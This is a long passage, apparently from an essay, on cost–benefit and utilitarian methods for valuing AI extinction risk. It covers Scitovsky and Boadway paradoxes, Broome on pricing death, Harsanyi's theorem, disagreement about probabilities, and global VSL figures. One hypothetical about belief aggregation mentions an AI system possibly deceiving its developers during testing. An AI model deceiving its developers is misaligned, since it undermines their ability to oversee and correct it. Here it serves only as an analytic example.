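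### When a change and its reversal both pass

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose Adam and Eve each prefer one loaf and one fish to two loaves or two fish. In the first situation, Adam has two loaves and Eve has one fish. In the second, Adam has one loaf and Eve has two fish.

Moving from the first to the second hurts Adam. But Eve could give him a fish. He would then have a loaf and a fish, which he prefers to his original two loaves, and she would have one fish, as before. So the move passes. Moving back hurts Eve, but Adam could give her a loaf. She would then have a loaf and a fish, which she prefers to two fish, and he would have one loaf, as he did before the move back, so that move passes too.

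Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction between two situations, but in 1955 Terence Gorman showed that with three, the stricter test can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Such reversals are unlikely when a policy slightly reduces everyone's risk of death. People can't transfer their safety to someone else, so any compensation has to be in money, and the amounts are too small to change much what people would pay for safety. If the person with $5 million in the square-root example became $100 poorer, the amount they would pay to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 would fall by a fifth of a cent. A reversal could happen only if the policy's costs and benefits were almost exactly equal, in which case the choice would hardly matter.

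A decision to halt or rush advanced AI would change what the economy produces and who owns the wealth, and so what people would pay for almost everything. A halt could therefore pass the willingness-to-pay test based on the wealth people have now, and lifting it could pass the same test later, after the halt has changed that wealth.

### When the sum is positive but nobody can pay

Analysts rarely carry out the Kaldor–Hicks test. Instead, they add up compensating variations by subtracting the losers' willingness to accept the change from the gainers' willingness to pay for it. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive even when the gainers could not fully compensate the losers.

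Suppose Adam and Eve now share eight loaves and eight fish, and have different tastes. Adam is as happy with one loaf as with two fish, and Eve is as happy with one fish as with two loaves. At first Adam has all the loaves and four fish, and Eve has the other four fish. A policy then moves four loaves and all of Adam's fish to Eve. Since Eve has both goods, her tastes set the prices, say $1 for a loaf and $2 for a fish.

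Adam's four remaining loaves are worth $4. He would be as well off as before with ten loaves, worth $10, so he needs $6 more. Eve has goods worth $20 and would be as well off as before with four fish, worth $8, so she could give up $12. The sum is +$6.

But the policy created nothing. There are only eight loaves, so Adam cannot buy ten at $1 each. To make him as well off as before, Eve would have to return everything she took, which would eliminate the $6 gain. Reversing the policy also yields a measured gain of $6 at the prices that would then hold.

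This happens because the policy changes prices. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that adding up money values is consistent if relative prices stay the same, which cost–benefit studies normally assume. That assumption is safe for the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, at about $3 per American per year. It is much less safe for Jones's published baseline of 15.8% of GDP, which would bid up researchers' wages and the price of chips. It fails for a policy that determines whether the economy grows at 2% or 30%.

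Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, generalized Boadway's example. In an economy where people only exchange goods, a move from one efficient distribution to another almost always has a positive sum, and so does the move back. They also showed that if a government can make lump-sum transfers (payments that do not depend on what people do), a positive sum is necessary for full compensation but not sufficient. A negative sum therefore proves that the gainers could not compensate the losers, but unless prices stay fixed, a positive sum does not prove that they could.

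Prices do stay the same for a small, uniform cut in risk, so only the first of Blackorby and Donaldson's objections still applies. They argue that the ethical judgments behind the sum are indefensible.

### Compensation that nobody pays

In Broome's example, the hovel of Lazarus, a poor man, slightly spoils the view from the castle of Dives, a rich man. Dives would pay a substantial amount to have the hovel moved somewhere less pleasant, and Lazarus would take the money because he is poor. Both are better off if Dives pays. But the policy passes the test even if Lazarus has to move and gets nothing, which would seriously harm him for the sake of a slightly better view.

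Vilfredo Pareto, whose work the test builds on, had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 1894, when he wanted compensation to count only if somebody carries it out (Kemp and Pezanis-Christou 1999). Hicks complained that reforms without compensation had produced "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name", and he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensating the losers.

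The main reply is that people who lose from one policy gain from others, so a government that adopts every policy with a positive total will eventually benefit nearly everyone. Zerbe and Scott tested this with a computer simulation in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*. Each run had up to 100 projects whose benefits exceeded their costs. The simulation gave the benefits to randomly chosen people and divided the costs roughly as the US income tax does. After about 20 projects, some 90% of people had gained overall. Further projects did not raise that share much, because the top tenth of taxpayers were paying about 70% of the costs.

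The result depends on benefits falling at random and independently from one project to the next. Zerbe and Scott admit that there is no reason to expect this of real policies. Cal, for example, has a low VSL in every safety program, so after 20 programs like the first he would be $4,000 behind.

Still, the reply has some force for spending on AI safety. A new road or clinic can compensate Cal for his $200, and the program, by lowering the risk of extinction, makes him more likely to be alive to use it.

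The argument that later policies make up for the losses from earlier ones doesn't apply to accepting extinction risk in return for AI's benefits. If the gamble fails, everybody loses at once and there are no later policies. Repeating the gamble makes things worse, since a society that accepts a 1% risk of extinction 20 times has an 18% chance of dying out along the way, and after 69 times the chance is even. Anyone defending such a gamble has to show that, taken alone, it improves each person's prospects at the moment of the decision. That is a much stronger condition than a positive sum, and it fails if the benefits go mostly to a few people while everyone bears the risk.

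### Does the price depend on not knowing who will die?

Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that the compensation test can never be used on a policy that causes deaths. Leaving bequests aside, he reasoned that money is useless to the dead, so no finite amount would compensate someone for an immediate death. Under the test's definition of cost, each death therefore costs an infinite amount.

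Economists avoid that result by pricing the risk ex ante, before anyone knows who will die, a method Broome traces to E. J. Mishan. Broome thinks people accept a finite payment only because the person who will die doesn't know it. The government doesn't know who will die either, but it knows that somebody will and that no amount of money would satisfy that person.

He supports this with several cases. In one, a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. Officials would have to reject the project if they opened the box, so they leave it shut and approve the project. In another, the government plans to close the only treatment center for a rare disease. It has test results showing who is ill, but the patients don't know yet, so they can still be compensated cheaply. A third case compares a project that kills one known person with one that kills a thousand unknown people, and the method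 ranks the second higher. Finally, if people ignore a risk of 1 in 10 million, a country of 50 million can kill five of its citizens at random and record no cost. Posner's rule of cutting the value of life a hundredfold for very small risks has nearly the same fault.

Broome concluded that money cannot measure the value of life and death, not that life is infinitely valuable or that every fatal policy is wrong. If analysts measured losses in roses, they would find many that no number of roses could make good, but this would show only that roses are a poor measure. Money can measure more losses than roses can, but Broome thought it fails in the same way for deaths.

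Broome's 2024 article is more favorable to putting a value on risk. He imagines a threat that will kill one random member of a group of people who are alike in every relevant way. Each possible death would be equally bad, so their average badness equals that of one named person's death. Broome concludes that society should pay the same to prevent either. He treats fairness as a separate matter, which may favor rescuing the named person because spreading a risk is fairer than concentrating it. In both papers, he holds that not knowing who will die should not lower the value placed on preventing the death.

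With extinction, nobody is ignorant of that. If it happens, everyone dies. What people don't know is whether it will happen.

Because of this, much of the 1978 argument no longer applies. A policy that will certainly kill 330,000 unknown Americans and one with a 0.1% chance of killing all 330 million expose each person to the same risk, and each person would want about the same payment to accept either. But under the first policy, the government knows there will be victims, and the survivors profit from the victims' ignorance. Under the second, there will most likely be no victims, and if there are, nobody survives to profit. The second policy therefore avoids the unfairness in the sealed box and clinic cases, provided everyone shares the benefits and knows equally little.

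The second condition may fail. Broome regards knowing only a probability as a kind of ignorance, which further research can often reduce. Whether a particular AI system would kill everyone may already depend on facts about how it works. If its developer withholds alarming test results, the public will accept the risk for too little money, just as the patients do when the government withholds their diagnoses. The secrecy is at fault in that case, and publishing the results would correct the problem.

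The point about compensation, on the other hand, is stronger for extinction. After an ordinary fatal policy, some people gain, and an economist can set their benefits against the deaths. After extinction no one is left to gain, so judged by that outcome, the policy has no benefits to weigh.

It is less clear how people react to a risk of this kind. In *Murdering Statistical Lives*, Linnerooth observes that the public would rather rescue a trapped miner than prevent future deaths on the highway, and asks whether this is because people know who is in danger or because they know that someone is. Extinction risk separates the two explanations, because people know who the potential victims are but not whether there will be any. If people are moved by the certainty of a death rather than by knowing who is in danger, they may respond to extinction risk as weakly as they do to highway deaths.

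### Payment before the event

Broome distinguishes two ways to measure a loss in money. The first is the payment that would restore a person's wellbeing after the loss, and for death no payment is enough. The second is the amount that, if taken from the person instead, would leave them just as badly off. This amount can be finite even for death. In the square-root model, losing all $5 million reduces a person's utility to zero, the same as death, so the second measure gives $5 million. Broome doubted that anyone could put this measure into practice, because it requires assigning a level of wellbeing to being dead. The models that Jones and others use set that level at zero.

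Compensation for extinction can only be paid in advance. After an ordinary accident, the victims' families can sue, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful. Extinction would leave no families or courts. At a VSL of $10 million, a company would have to pay each American about $10,000 to compensate them for an added 0.1% risk of extinction. The total would be $3.3 trillion, about a tenth of annual US GDP.

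The company would not have the money, because most of AI's benefits would come later, and only if humanity survived. It could promise people a share of those benefits, and a large enough share might make the risk worth taking, as it does in Jones's models, where all the extra consumption goes to survivors. But the company would pay that share only if extinction had not happened.

Someone paid in advance also has to spend the money before the danger arrives. If the danger is ten years away, a retired person can use most of $10,000 in that time, but a small child mostly cannot, even though the child has far more years to lose.

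## What does Harsanyi's theorem say should be added up?

A government could add up the wellbeing that each person would lose in a catastrophe, instead of what each would pay to avoid it. Utilitarians have always wanted to sum wellbeing, but Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never explained why they should use a sum instead of a formula that gives extra weight to people who are badly off. The economist John Harsanyi offered an explanation in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), which derives the sum from premises about how people and societies should choose when they face risk.

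### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible states of society. A policy that leaves a 1% chance of extinction is a lottery in this sense. He makes three assumptions:

1. Each individual's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory. This means that one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.
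2. Society's preferences obey expected utility theory too. "Society" here can be an official or anyone else who judges what is better overall.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

It follows that for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + k,

where W is society's utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' utilities, and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights. The constant k raises or lowers every option equally, so it never affects a choice.

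These assumptions allow a person's weight to be zero or negative, so society could ignore that person's gain or count it as a loss. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the usual remedy, which is to strengthen the third assumption so that society prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference. All the weights can then be positive.

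### A proof for two people

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) proves the two-person case with little more than coin tosses. For each of two people, Ann and Ben, the proof assigns a utility of 0 to a bad outcome and 1 to a good one. If Ann gives some other outcome a utility of 0.6, she considers it exactly as good as a 60% chance of her good outcome and a 40% chance of her bad one.

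We also need a scale for society's utility. Let it be 0 when both people get their bad outcomes and 1 when both get their good ones. Let v be society's utility when only Ann gets her good outcome, and w its utility when only Ben gets his.

Suppose Ann gets an outcome with utility a while Ben gets his bad outcome. Ann is indifferent between her outcome and a lottery with probability a of her good outcome, and swapping one for the other doesn't affect Ben. Society must therefore value the two equally, at a × v. By the same reasoning, an outcome with utility b for Ben, while Ann gets her bad outcome, is worth b × w to society.

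Now let x be society's utility when Ann gets a and Ben gets b together, and compare two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared toss | Ann gets a, Ben gets b | Ann gets 0, Ben gets 0 |
| Split toss | Ann gets a, Ben gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Ben gets b |

Both tosses give Ann an even chance of a and Ben an even chance of b. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so society must be indifferent too. The shared toss is worth ½x to society, and the split toss is worth ½av + ½bw. Therefore

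x = va + wb.

Society's utility is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's. The proof assumes that society values each toss at the average of its two results and ignores whether Ann and Ben share the same luck. Critics such as the economist Peter Diamond would not accept this.

The proof also assumes that people's outcomes can be combined freely, so that Ann could get her good outcome while Ben gets his bad one. Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992. Extinction seems to violate the assumption, since it kills Ann and Ben together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that an ethical theory can rank situations that are merely possible, and it is possible for Ann to live and Ben to die.

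The theorem still holds without free combination, but the weights may not be unique. If the only possible outcomes were that everyone lives as now or everyone dies, any positive weights would rank all lotteries in the same order. The weights matter when a policy also has costs that some people bear more than others.

### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not require v to equal w, so society could count Ann's utility ten times as heavily as Ben's. Calling their weights equal also means nothing until someone fixes the units. If an analyst multiplies all of Ann's utility numbers by ten and divides her weight by ten, society's ranking of policies stays the same. Harsanyi later proposed choosing units that make all the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. They prefer his view from 1955, when he accepted that different observers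 would weight people differently.

To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality: two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. An outcome with Ann at a high level and Ben at a low one must then be as good as the reverse, so

U_Ann(high) + U_Ben(low) = U_Ann(low) + U_Ben(high).

Rearranging gives

U_Ann(high) − U_Ann(low) = U_Ben(high) − U_Ben(low).

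Raising someone from the low level to the high one therefore adds the same amount to the total, whoever they are. The principle makes sense only if people can compare Ann's level with Ben's, a kind of comparison that Robbins and Hicks had ruled out.

The theorem also doesn't specify whose utilities belong in the sum. The version in Greaves, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, assumes a fixed, finite population, which could be only the people alive today or could also include a fixed list of future people. With a fixed population, maximizing the total is equivalent to maximizing the average, as long as the average includes the people who die. An average over survivors alone could rise if a catastrophe killed the worst off.

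### Choosing without knowing who one will be

Harsanyi had a separate argument that gives equal weights directly. Imagine an observer who must choose between policies before learning which member of society they will be. The observer has the same chance of being each of the n people and will take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If the observer obeys expected utility theory, the value of a policy to them is

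(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n.

For extinction risk, the observer would have an equal chance of being any of the 8.2 billion people alive today, from a newborn to someone with a month to live.

Harsanyi claimed that this result follows "without any additional ethical postulates", in a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. That is too strong, because the equal weights come from the equal chances, which need their own defense. Harsanyi relied on an old rule that a person with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher John Rawls rejected the rule, along with the use of probabilities in such deep ignorance, and argued that the observer should choose the arrangement that is best for whoever ends up worst off. Mongin and Pivato note that if observers may instead pick their own probabilities, each arrives at a different set of weights.

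The observer also has to judge what a life is like for someone with entirely different tastes. Mongin and Pivato doubt that Alice could take on every relevant feature of Cleopatra or Shakespeare. And if the observer gives up all their own preferences, it is unclear who is left to make the choice. The thought experiment is a good way to explain why everyone should count equally, but it is unlikely to convince anyone who isn't already inclined to agree.

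### Pricing extinction without money

Suppose a fixed population faces a probability q of extinction now. Set each person's utility from dying at zero. This is harmless, because adding a constant to one person's utilities changes no ranking. Let Lᵢ be the utility that person i can expect from the rest of life if extinction doesn't happen. Then

W = (1 − q) × (a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + … + aₙLₙ).

Lowering q by a small amount Δ raises W by

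Δ × (a₁L₁ + a₂L₂ + … + aₙLₙ).

This formula doesn't include money, and a person's income matters only as far as it makes the rest of their life better. Expressing the result in dollars would require dividing it by the marginal utility of money.

A rough figure comes from giving everyone equal weight and counting each year of life as one unit. With 8.2 billion people and an average of 40 years left, the sum is 328 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth 328 million years, or about 15 days per person.

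Costs have to be measured in the same units as benefits. A safety program that made everyone's life 1% worse for four years would be as bad for each person as losing 15 days of life, so its costs would roughly equal its benefits. Cal's VSL was a tenth of Ann's, but he counts as much as she does if he has as many good years ahead. A child with 75 years ahead counts for more than either.

### Do the utilities measure wellbeing?

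Counting each year as one unit was an extra assumption. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between 20 more years of life for certain and an even chance of 80 more years or immediate death. Their utility for 80 years is then twice their utility for 20 years. If everyone has such preferences, a child with 80 years ahead counts twice as much in the extinction sum as a person with 20 years ahead, whereas a sum of years would count the child four times as much.

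Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi had not defended utilitarianism, because the theorem involves "no independent concept of individual utilities", only numbers that predict choices between lotteries (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015, *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*). John Weymark added that the plain sum depends on a convention. If an analyst cubes the utility a person gives each lottery, the new numbers rank the lotteries in the same order and so describe the person's preferences equally well, but society's utility is no longer a simple sum of them.

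If utility rises more slowly than wellbeing, as with lifespan in the example, adding up utilities gives priority to people who are worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the theorem is important even then, because it implies that a society that accepts Harsanyi's premises and treats people impartially must be as averse to inequality in wellbeing as individuals are to risk in their own wellbeing.

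Broome's reply starts from what Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected wellbeing is at least as high. Taken as a factual claim, this looks wrong. It implies that keeping a moderate amount of wellbeing is no better than staking it all on double or nothing, which Broome admits is hard to believe. But he suspects that "double" has no settled meaning here, in which case the hypothesis can serve as a definition. Greaves, who calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", argues similarly that "wellbeing" may have been ambiguous before decision theory, just as "twice the size" could refer to a box's length or its volume.

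On this view, the person in the lifespan example gets twice as much wellbeing from 80 years as from 20, because later years add less. That is a reasonable description of some people. Others would say that every year is equally good and that they dislike gambling with their lives. The time trade-off, a method used by health economists, fits the second description. It measures how good a state of health is by how many years in that state a person would give up for a shorter time in good health. But it assumes that the value of a life is the sum of its years.

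Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining wellbeing. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total wellbeing, measured without reference to lotteries. They then assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying Harsanyi's premises. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking follows a weighted sum of utilities, and this sum must rank riskless outcomes the same way total wellbeing does.

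This makes each person's utility a straight-line function of their wellbeing. Moving one unit of wellbeing from Ann to Ben leaves total wellbeing unchanged, so it must also leave the weighted sum of utilities unchanged, however much wellbeing each had at the start. That is possible only if every extra unit of wellbeing adds the same amount to a person's utility. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must therefore rank policies by a weighted sum of wellbeing, though the weights need not be equal.

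The argument shows that a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises can treat the utilities in his theorem as measures of wellbeing. It won't persuade someone who thinks people are right to be cautious with their own wellbeing, because the extension to lotteries is then impossible. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge this limit, saying that they are answering Sen and do not claim to have established utilitarianism.

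The objection matters when society adds one person's utility to another's. In the extinction sum, it mostly affects how much the young count relative to the old. It doesn't matter for one person deciding how much to give up for a lower risk of death, because their own preferences between gambles are the right basis for that decision.

### When people disagree about the danger

The formula for W uses a single probability of extinction for the whole population, but estimates vary widely, as the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts showed. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported an estimate higher than either group's. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll from the same month in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk, though one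 respondent could have meant 1% by "moderate" and another 30%.

Experts and superforecasters disagree much less about smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

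Harsanyi's theorem does not hold when people assign different probabilities to the same event. Mongin proved in 1995 that if two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, no society can obey expected utility theory and also respect all their unanimous preferences. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs* (1979), Hylland and Zeckhauser considered a group that forms its probabilities from its members' probabilities and its values from their values. If such a group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another, it must always adopt the probabilities of one particular member.

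An example shows the conflict. A government proposes a safety review of a powerful AI system now in limited use. If the system passes, the developer can release it everywhere, and if it fails, the government bans it. Ann owns shares in the developer. Ben would lose his job if the system were released everywhere. The table gives their utilities compared with leaving things as they are.

| | System passes | System fails | Own estimate that it passes | Expected gain |
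|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +10 | −20 | 80% | +4 |
| Ben | −20 | +10 | 20% | +4 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | | |

Ann and Ben both want the review, Ann because she expects the system to pass and Ben because he expects it to fail. But the total falls by 10 whether it passes or fails, so an official who gives them equal weight should reject the review, whatever probability the official assigns to each outcome. Respecting their shared preference would mean approving it.

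Mongin argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) that agreement of this kind gives society no reason to act. Ann and Ben agree only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about what they want. The duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) has the same structure. Each gentleman gains 1 by winning and loses 5 by dying, and each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer to fight.

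Spurious agreement is a less serious problem for a program that only lowers the risk of extinction. People may disagree about how far it lowers the risk, but nearly all of them want to survive, so their support is genuine. Spurious agreement becomes likely when a policy also determines who gets rich or loses a job, as a decision to release or halt advanced AI would.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that society respect unanimous preferences between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that society's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that society's probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities.

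However, averaging can lose information. Mongin and Pivato have a numerical example that fits AI well. Suppose a system behaves strangely in a test, and two inspectors agree on a 49% chance of a software bug, a 49% chance of a fault in the test, and a 2% chance that the system is deceiving its developers. One inspector then finds evidence that rules out a fault in the test, and the other finds evidence that rules out a software bug. Each now puts deception at about 4%, so the average is also about 4%, even though their combined evidence rules out everything except deception.

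Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, favors summing people's values but combining their beliefs with a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. This also lets the group update consistently when new evidence arrives. It gives the right answer in the inspectors' case, because an explanation that either inspector has ruled out gets a probability of zero.

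The choice of rule greatly affects the price of AI risk. With equal weights, the ordinary average of the tournament's two forecasts of extinction by 2050 (0.03% and 1.1%) is 0.57%, and the geometric average is 0.18%. Removing a tenth of the risk is therefore worth about three times as much under the ordinary average.

### Whose probabilities belong in a money sum?

Summing willingness to pay requires the same choice. Suppose a program would remove 1% of whatever extinction risk exists, and everyone has a VSL of $10 million. Half the population thinks the risk is 10%. These people believe the program lowers their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, so they would pay $10,000 each. The other half thinks the risk is 0.03% and would pay $30 each. The average is $5,015. If the government instead uses an expert estimate of 1%, the program is worth $1,000 a person. A program that costs $2,000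 a person would therefore pass a cost-benefit test based on people's own beliefs but fail one based on the expert estimate.

The Kaldor–Hicks test, taken literally, uses people's own beliefs, since it is based on what they would actually pay. This gives rich people's beliefs more weight. If the worried half of the population has a VSL of $10 million and the other half has a VSL of $1 million, the average payment is about $5,000. If the two VSLs are swapped, the average payment is $515, even though the mix of beliefs in the population is the same.

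Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities from experts and their own judgment, and only the value of a life from the public. EPA similarly relies on epidemiologists for the number of deaths. Mongin and Pivato give the main reason for this practice, which is that evidence can show that a person's probabilities are wrong but not that their tastes are. The drawback is that the government will sometimes reject a program that every citizen would pay for.

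Overriding the public's beliefs about risk is harder to defend for AI than for air pollution, because an official who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has little evidence that a citizen who puts it at 10% or 0.03% is wrong.

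## When do the two sums agree, and when do they part?

A person's marginal utility of money converts what a policy is worth to them in dollars into what it adds to their wellbeing. If a small cut in risk is worth $100 to someone, it is as good for them as getting $100, so it raises their utility by 100 times their marginal utility of money.

Let mᵢ be a policy's net value to person i in dollars, meaning what they would pay for it minus what it costs them. Let λᵢ be that person's marginal utility of money. The money sum is

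m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ.

The weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's theorem changes by

a₁λ₁m₁ + a₂λ₂m₂ + … + aₙλₙmₙ.

This is the money sum with each person's dollars multiplied by their marginal utility of money, λᵢ, and by the weight society gives them, aᵢ. The conversion works only for small changes, because a large gain or loss would change λᵢ.

If everyone gains from a policy, every term in both sums is positive, so the policy passes under both. The sums can disagree only when some people gain and others lose. Even then they agree if aᵢλᵢ is the same for everyone, because one sum is then a fixed multiple of the other.

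That condition holds when people are identical and weighted equally. Jones uses a representative agent to model such a population, so his results are the same whether measured in money or wellbeing. The condition would also hold if a government had redistributed income until an extra dollar was worth the same to everybody.

Failing that, an analyst can force the sums to agree by using Negishi weights, which weight each person in inverse proportion to their marginal utility of money. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, point out that for small changes, ordinary cost-benefit analysis is equivalent to a utilitarian sum with these weights.

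Harsanyi's premises don't specify the weights, so they allow Negishi weights. But these count a richer person's wellbeing for more, which the principle of impartiality rules out. They also change with income, so if AI made a poor person rich, that person's wellbeing would count for more, and an analyst would have to choose between the old and new weights.

### A richer and a poorer person

Suppose two people have the yearly utility 7 − 1/c from *The A.I. Dilemma*, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average, about $40,000 a year. One person consumes the average and the other a quarter of it. A program would cut the risk that both die by one percentage point. The table shows what the cut is worth to each of them at the VSL rate, as a yearly payment for life.

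| | Richer person | Poorer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Yearly utility | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Marginal utility of money | 1 | 16 | |
| Willingness to pay | 0.06 ($2,400) | 0.0019 ($75) | 0.0619 ($2,475) |
| Gain in utility | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The richer person would pay 32 times as much as the poorer one but would gain only twice as much utility. The remaining factor of 16 comes from the difference in marginal utility.

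Suppose the program costs 0.04, or $1,600 a year. The money sum is then 0.0619 − 0.04, or about +0.022, however the two people share the cost, but the utilitarian sum depends on who pays.

| How they share the cost | Richer person's utility | Poorer person's utility | Utilitarian sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | +0.04 | −0.29 | −0.25 |
| In proportion to consumption | +0.028 | −0.098 | −0.07 |
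| In proportion to willingness to pay | +0.021 | +0.011 | +0.032 |
| The richer person pays it all | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.05 |

If the two people split the cost equally, the poorer one pays $800 a year for a cut worth $75 to them, and the cut is worthwhile by the money sum but not by the utilitarian sum. If they each pay in proportion to what the cut is worth to them, both gain and it is worthwhile by either sum.

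The money sum can also be stricter than the utilitarian sum. If the program cost 0.07 and the richer person paid all of it, the money sum would be slightly negative. The utilitarian sum would still be positive, because the richer person would lose 0.01 and the poorer one would gain 0.03.

Under the money sum, the program is worth buying at any price up to $2,475 a year. Under the utilitarian sum, the limit depends on who pays. It is $3,600 if the richer person pays and $225 if the poorer person does.

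These results depend on a risk aversion of 2. With log utility, the poorer person's marginal utility is 4 instead of 16, and they would pay about $460. An equal split then narrowly passes the utilitarian test (+0.006), and both people gain if they pay in proportion to consumption.

The evidence on VSLs is closer to the log case. If willingness to pay is proportional to income, a tax proportional to income makes everyone better off whenever the money sum is positive. American estimates suggest that willingness to pay rises more slowly than income, so poorer workers would give up a larger share of their pay for safety than richer ones. The two sums should therefore usually agree when an income tax funds the program, and are more likely to disagree when everyone pays the same fee.

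### What are the world's lives worth?

Differences in income are much larger between countries than within the United States. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated a VSL for 189 countries. They started from an American figure of $9.6 million and scaled it by income:

VSL in a country = US VSL × (income per person there / US income per person)^η.

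Here η is the income elasticity of the VSL. They put it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 elsewhere, based on 953 estimates from 68 labor market studies. They used 1.0 to calculate each country's VSL, which ranges from $45,000 in Burundi to $18.3 million in Bermuda.

Multiplying their averages by the approximate population of each group of countries in 2015 gives a total for the world.

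| Countries | People | Average VSL | Total | Share of people | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.64 billion | $107,000 | $0.07 quadrillion | 9% | 0.6% |
| Lower-middle income | 2.93 billion | $420,000 | $1.2 quadrillion | 40% | 10% |
| Upper-middle income | 2.59 billion | $1.23 million | $3.2 quadrillion | 35% | 26% |
| High income | 1.19 billion | $6.4 million | $7.6 quadrillion | 16% | 63% |
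| World | 7.35 billion | $1.65 million | $12 quadrillion | 100% | 100% |

The total is rough, because each group's average gives small and large countries equal weight. India's VSL, for example, is $275,000, well below its group's average of $420,000. But a different calculation gives a similar total. With an elasticity of 1, every country's VSL is 172 times its income per person, so the world total is 172 times world income, or about $13 quadrillion. Each country's share of that total equals its share of world income.

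If every life is valued at the American figure of $9.6 million, the total is $71 quadrillion, nearly six times the total at the world average of $1.65 million. The forecasting post that valued AI risk worldwide took the same approach, using $7 million per life. If it had used the world average, its price for removing 1% of the AI extinction risk by 2050 would have been about $21 billion instead of $89 billion.

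The right total depends on who pays. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk, a person in Burundi would pay about $45. At the uniform American value, the same cut is worth $9,600, which is 37 years of average income there. That is an absurd measure of what Burundians should pay, but it makes more sense as a measure of what Americans should pay to protect people in Burundi, because a life there counts the same as an American one and Americans can more easily spare the money. A utilitarian would still adjust it for differences in how long and how well people live.

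The figures for poor countries are also weak. Of the 13 countries outside the United States in Viscusi and Masterman's data, only India and Pakistan were lower-middle income, and none was low income. The values for the poorest people are therefore extrapolated beyond the evidence, and they depend heavily on the elasticity used. Raising it from the American figure of 0.52 to 2 cuts the value of a life in a low-income country from $931,000 to about $1,000, and the world total from $24 quadrillion to $5.5 quadrillion.

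Differences in official VSLs between rich countries often have little to do with income. Ord's objection that Shulman and Thornley's package would fail a British cost-benefit test rested partly on Britain's low VSL. Viscusi and Masterman report that Britain's transport department used $2.3 million in 2015, but their own method gives $7.4 million. With a VSL that close to the American one, the package would be worth roughly $1.2 trillion to Britain on the preferred inputs, about three times its cost.

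### Why do American agencies use one value for everyone?

Adler and colleagues note strong public and political resistance in the United States to varying the VSL by income. Officials rejected a higher VSL for airline passengers, who are richer than average, even though the passengers would have paid for the extra safety themselves. Yet agencies do adjust the VSL for income over time. The US Department of Transportation, for example, raises its VSL every year partly because Americans are getting richer.

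In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2023) sets out the cases for and against a uniform VSL. Supporters say it respects people's equality, takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich, and avoids the insult of giving some lives a lower official value. Opponents say it makes poor people buy more safety than they want. Sunstein argues that the effect of a uniform VSL on the poor depends mostly on who pays.

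In his examples, poor people have a VSL of $1 million, rich people have one of $20 million, and the government uses $10 million. A poor person would pay $10 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, but the government values removing it at $100. If the government pays for safety programs in poor communities, using the higher figure gives residents more protection at no cost to them. If it instead requires safer cars and buyers pay the full cost, a poor buyer may have to spend $100 on something worth $10 to them.

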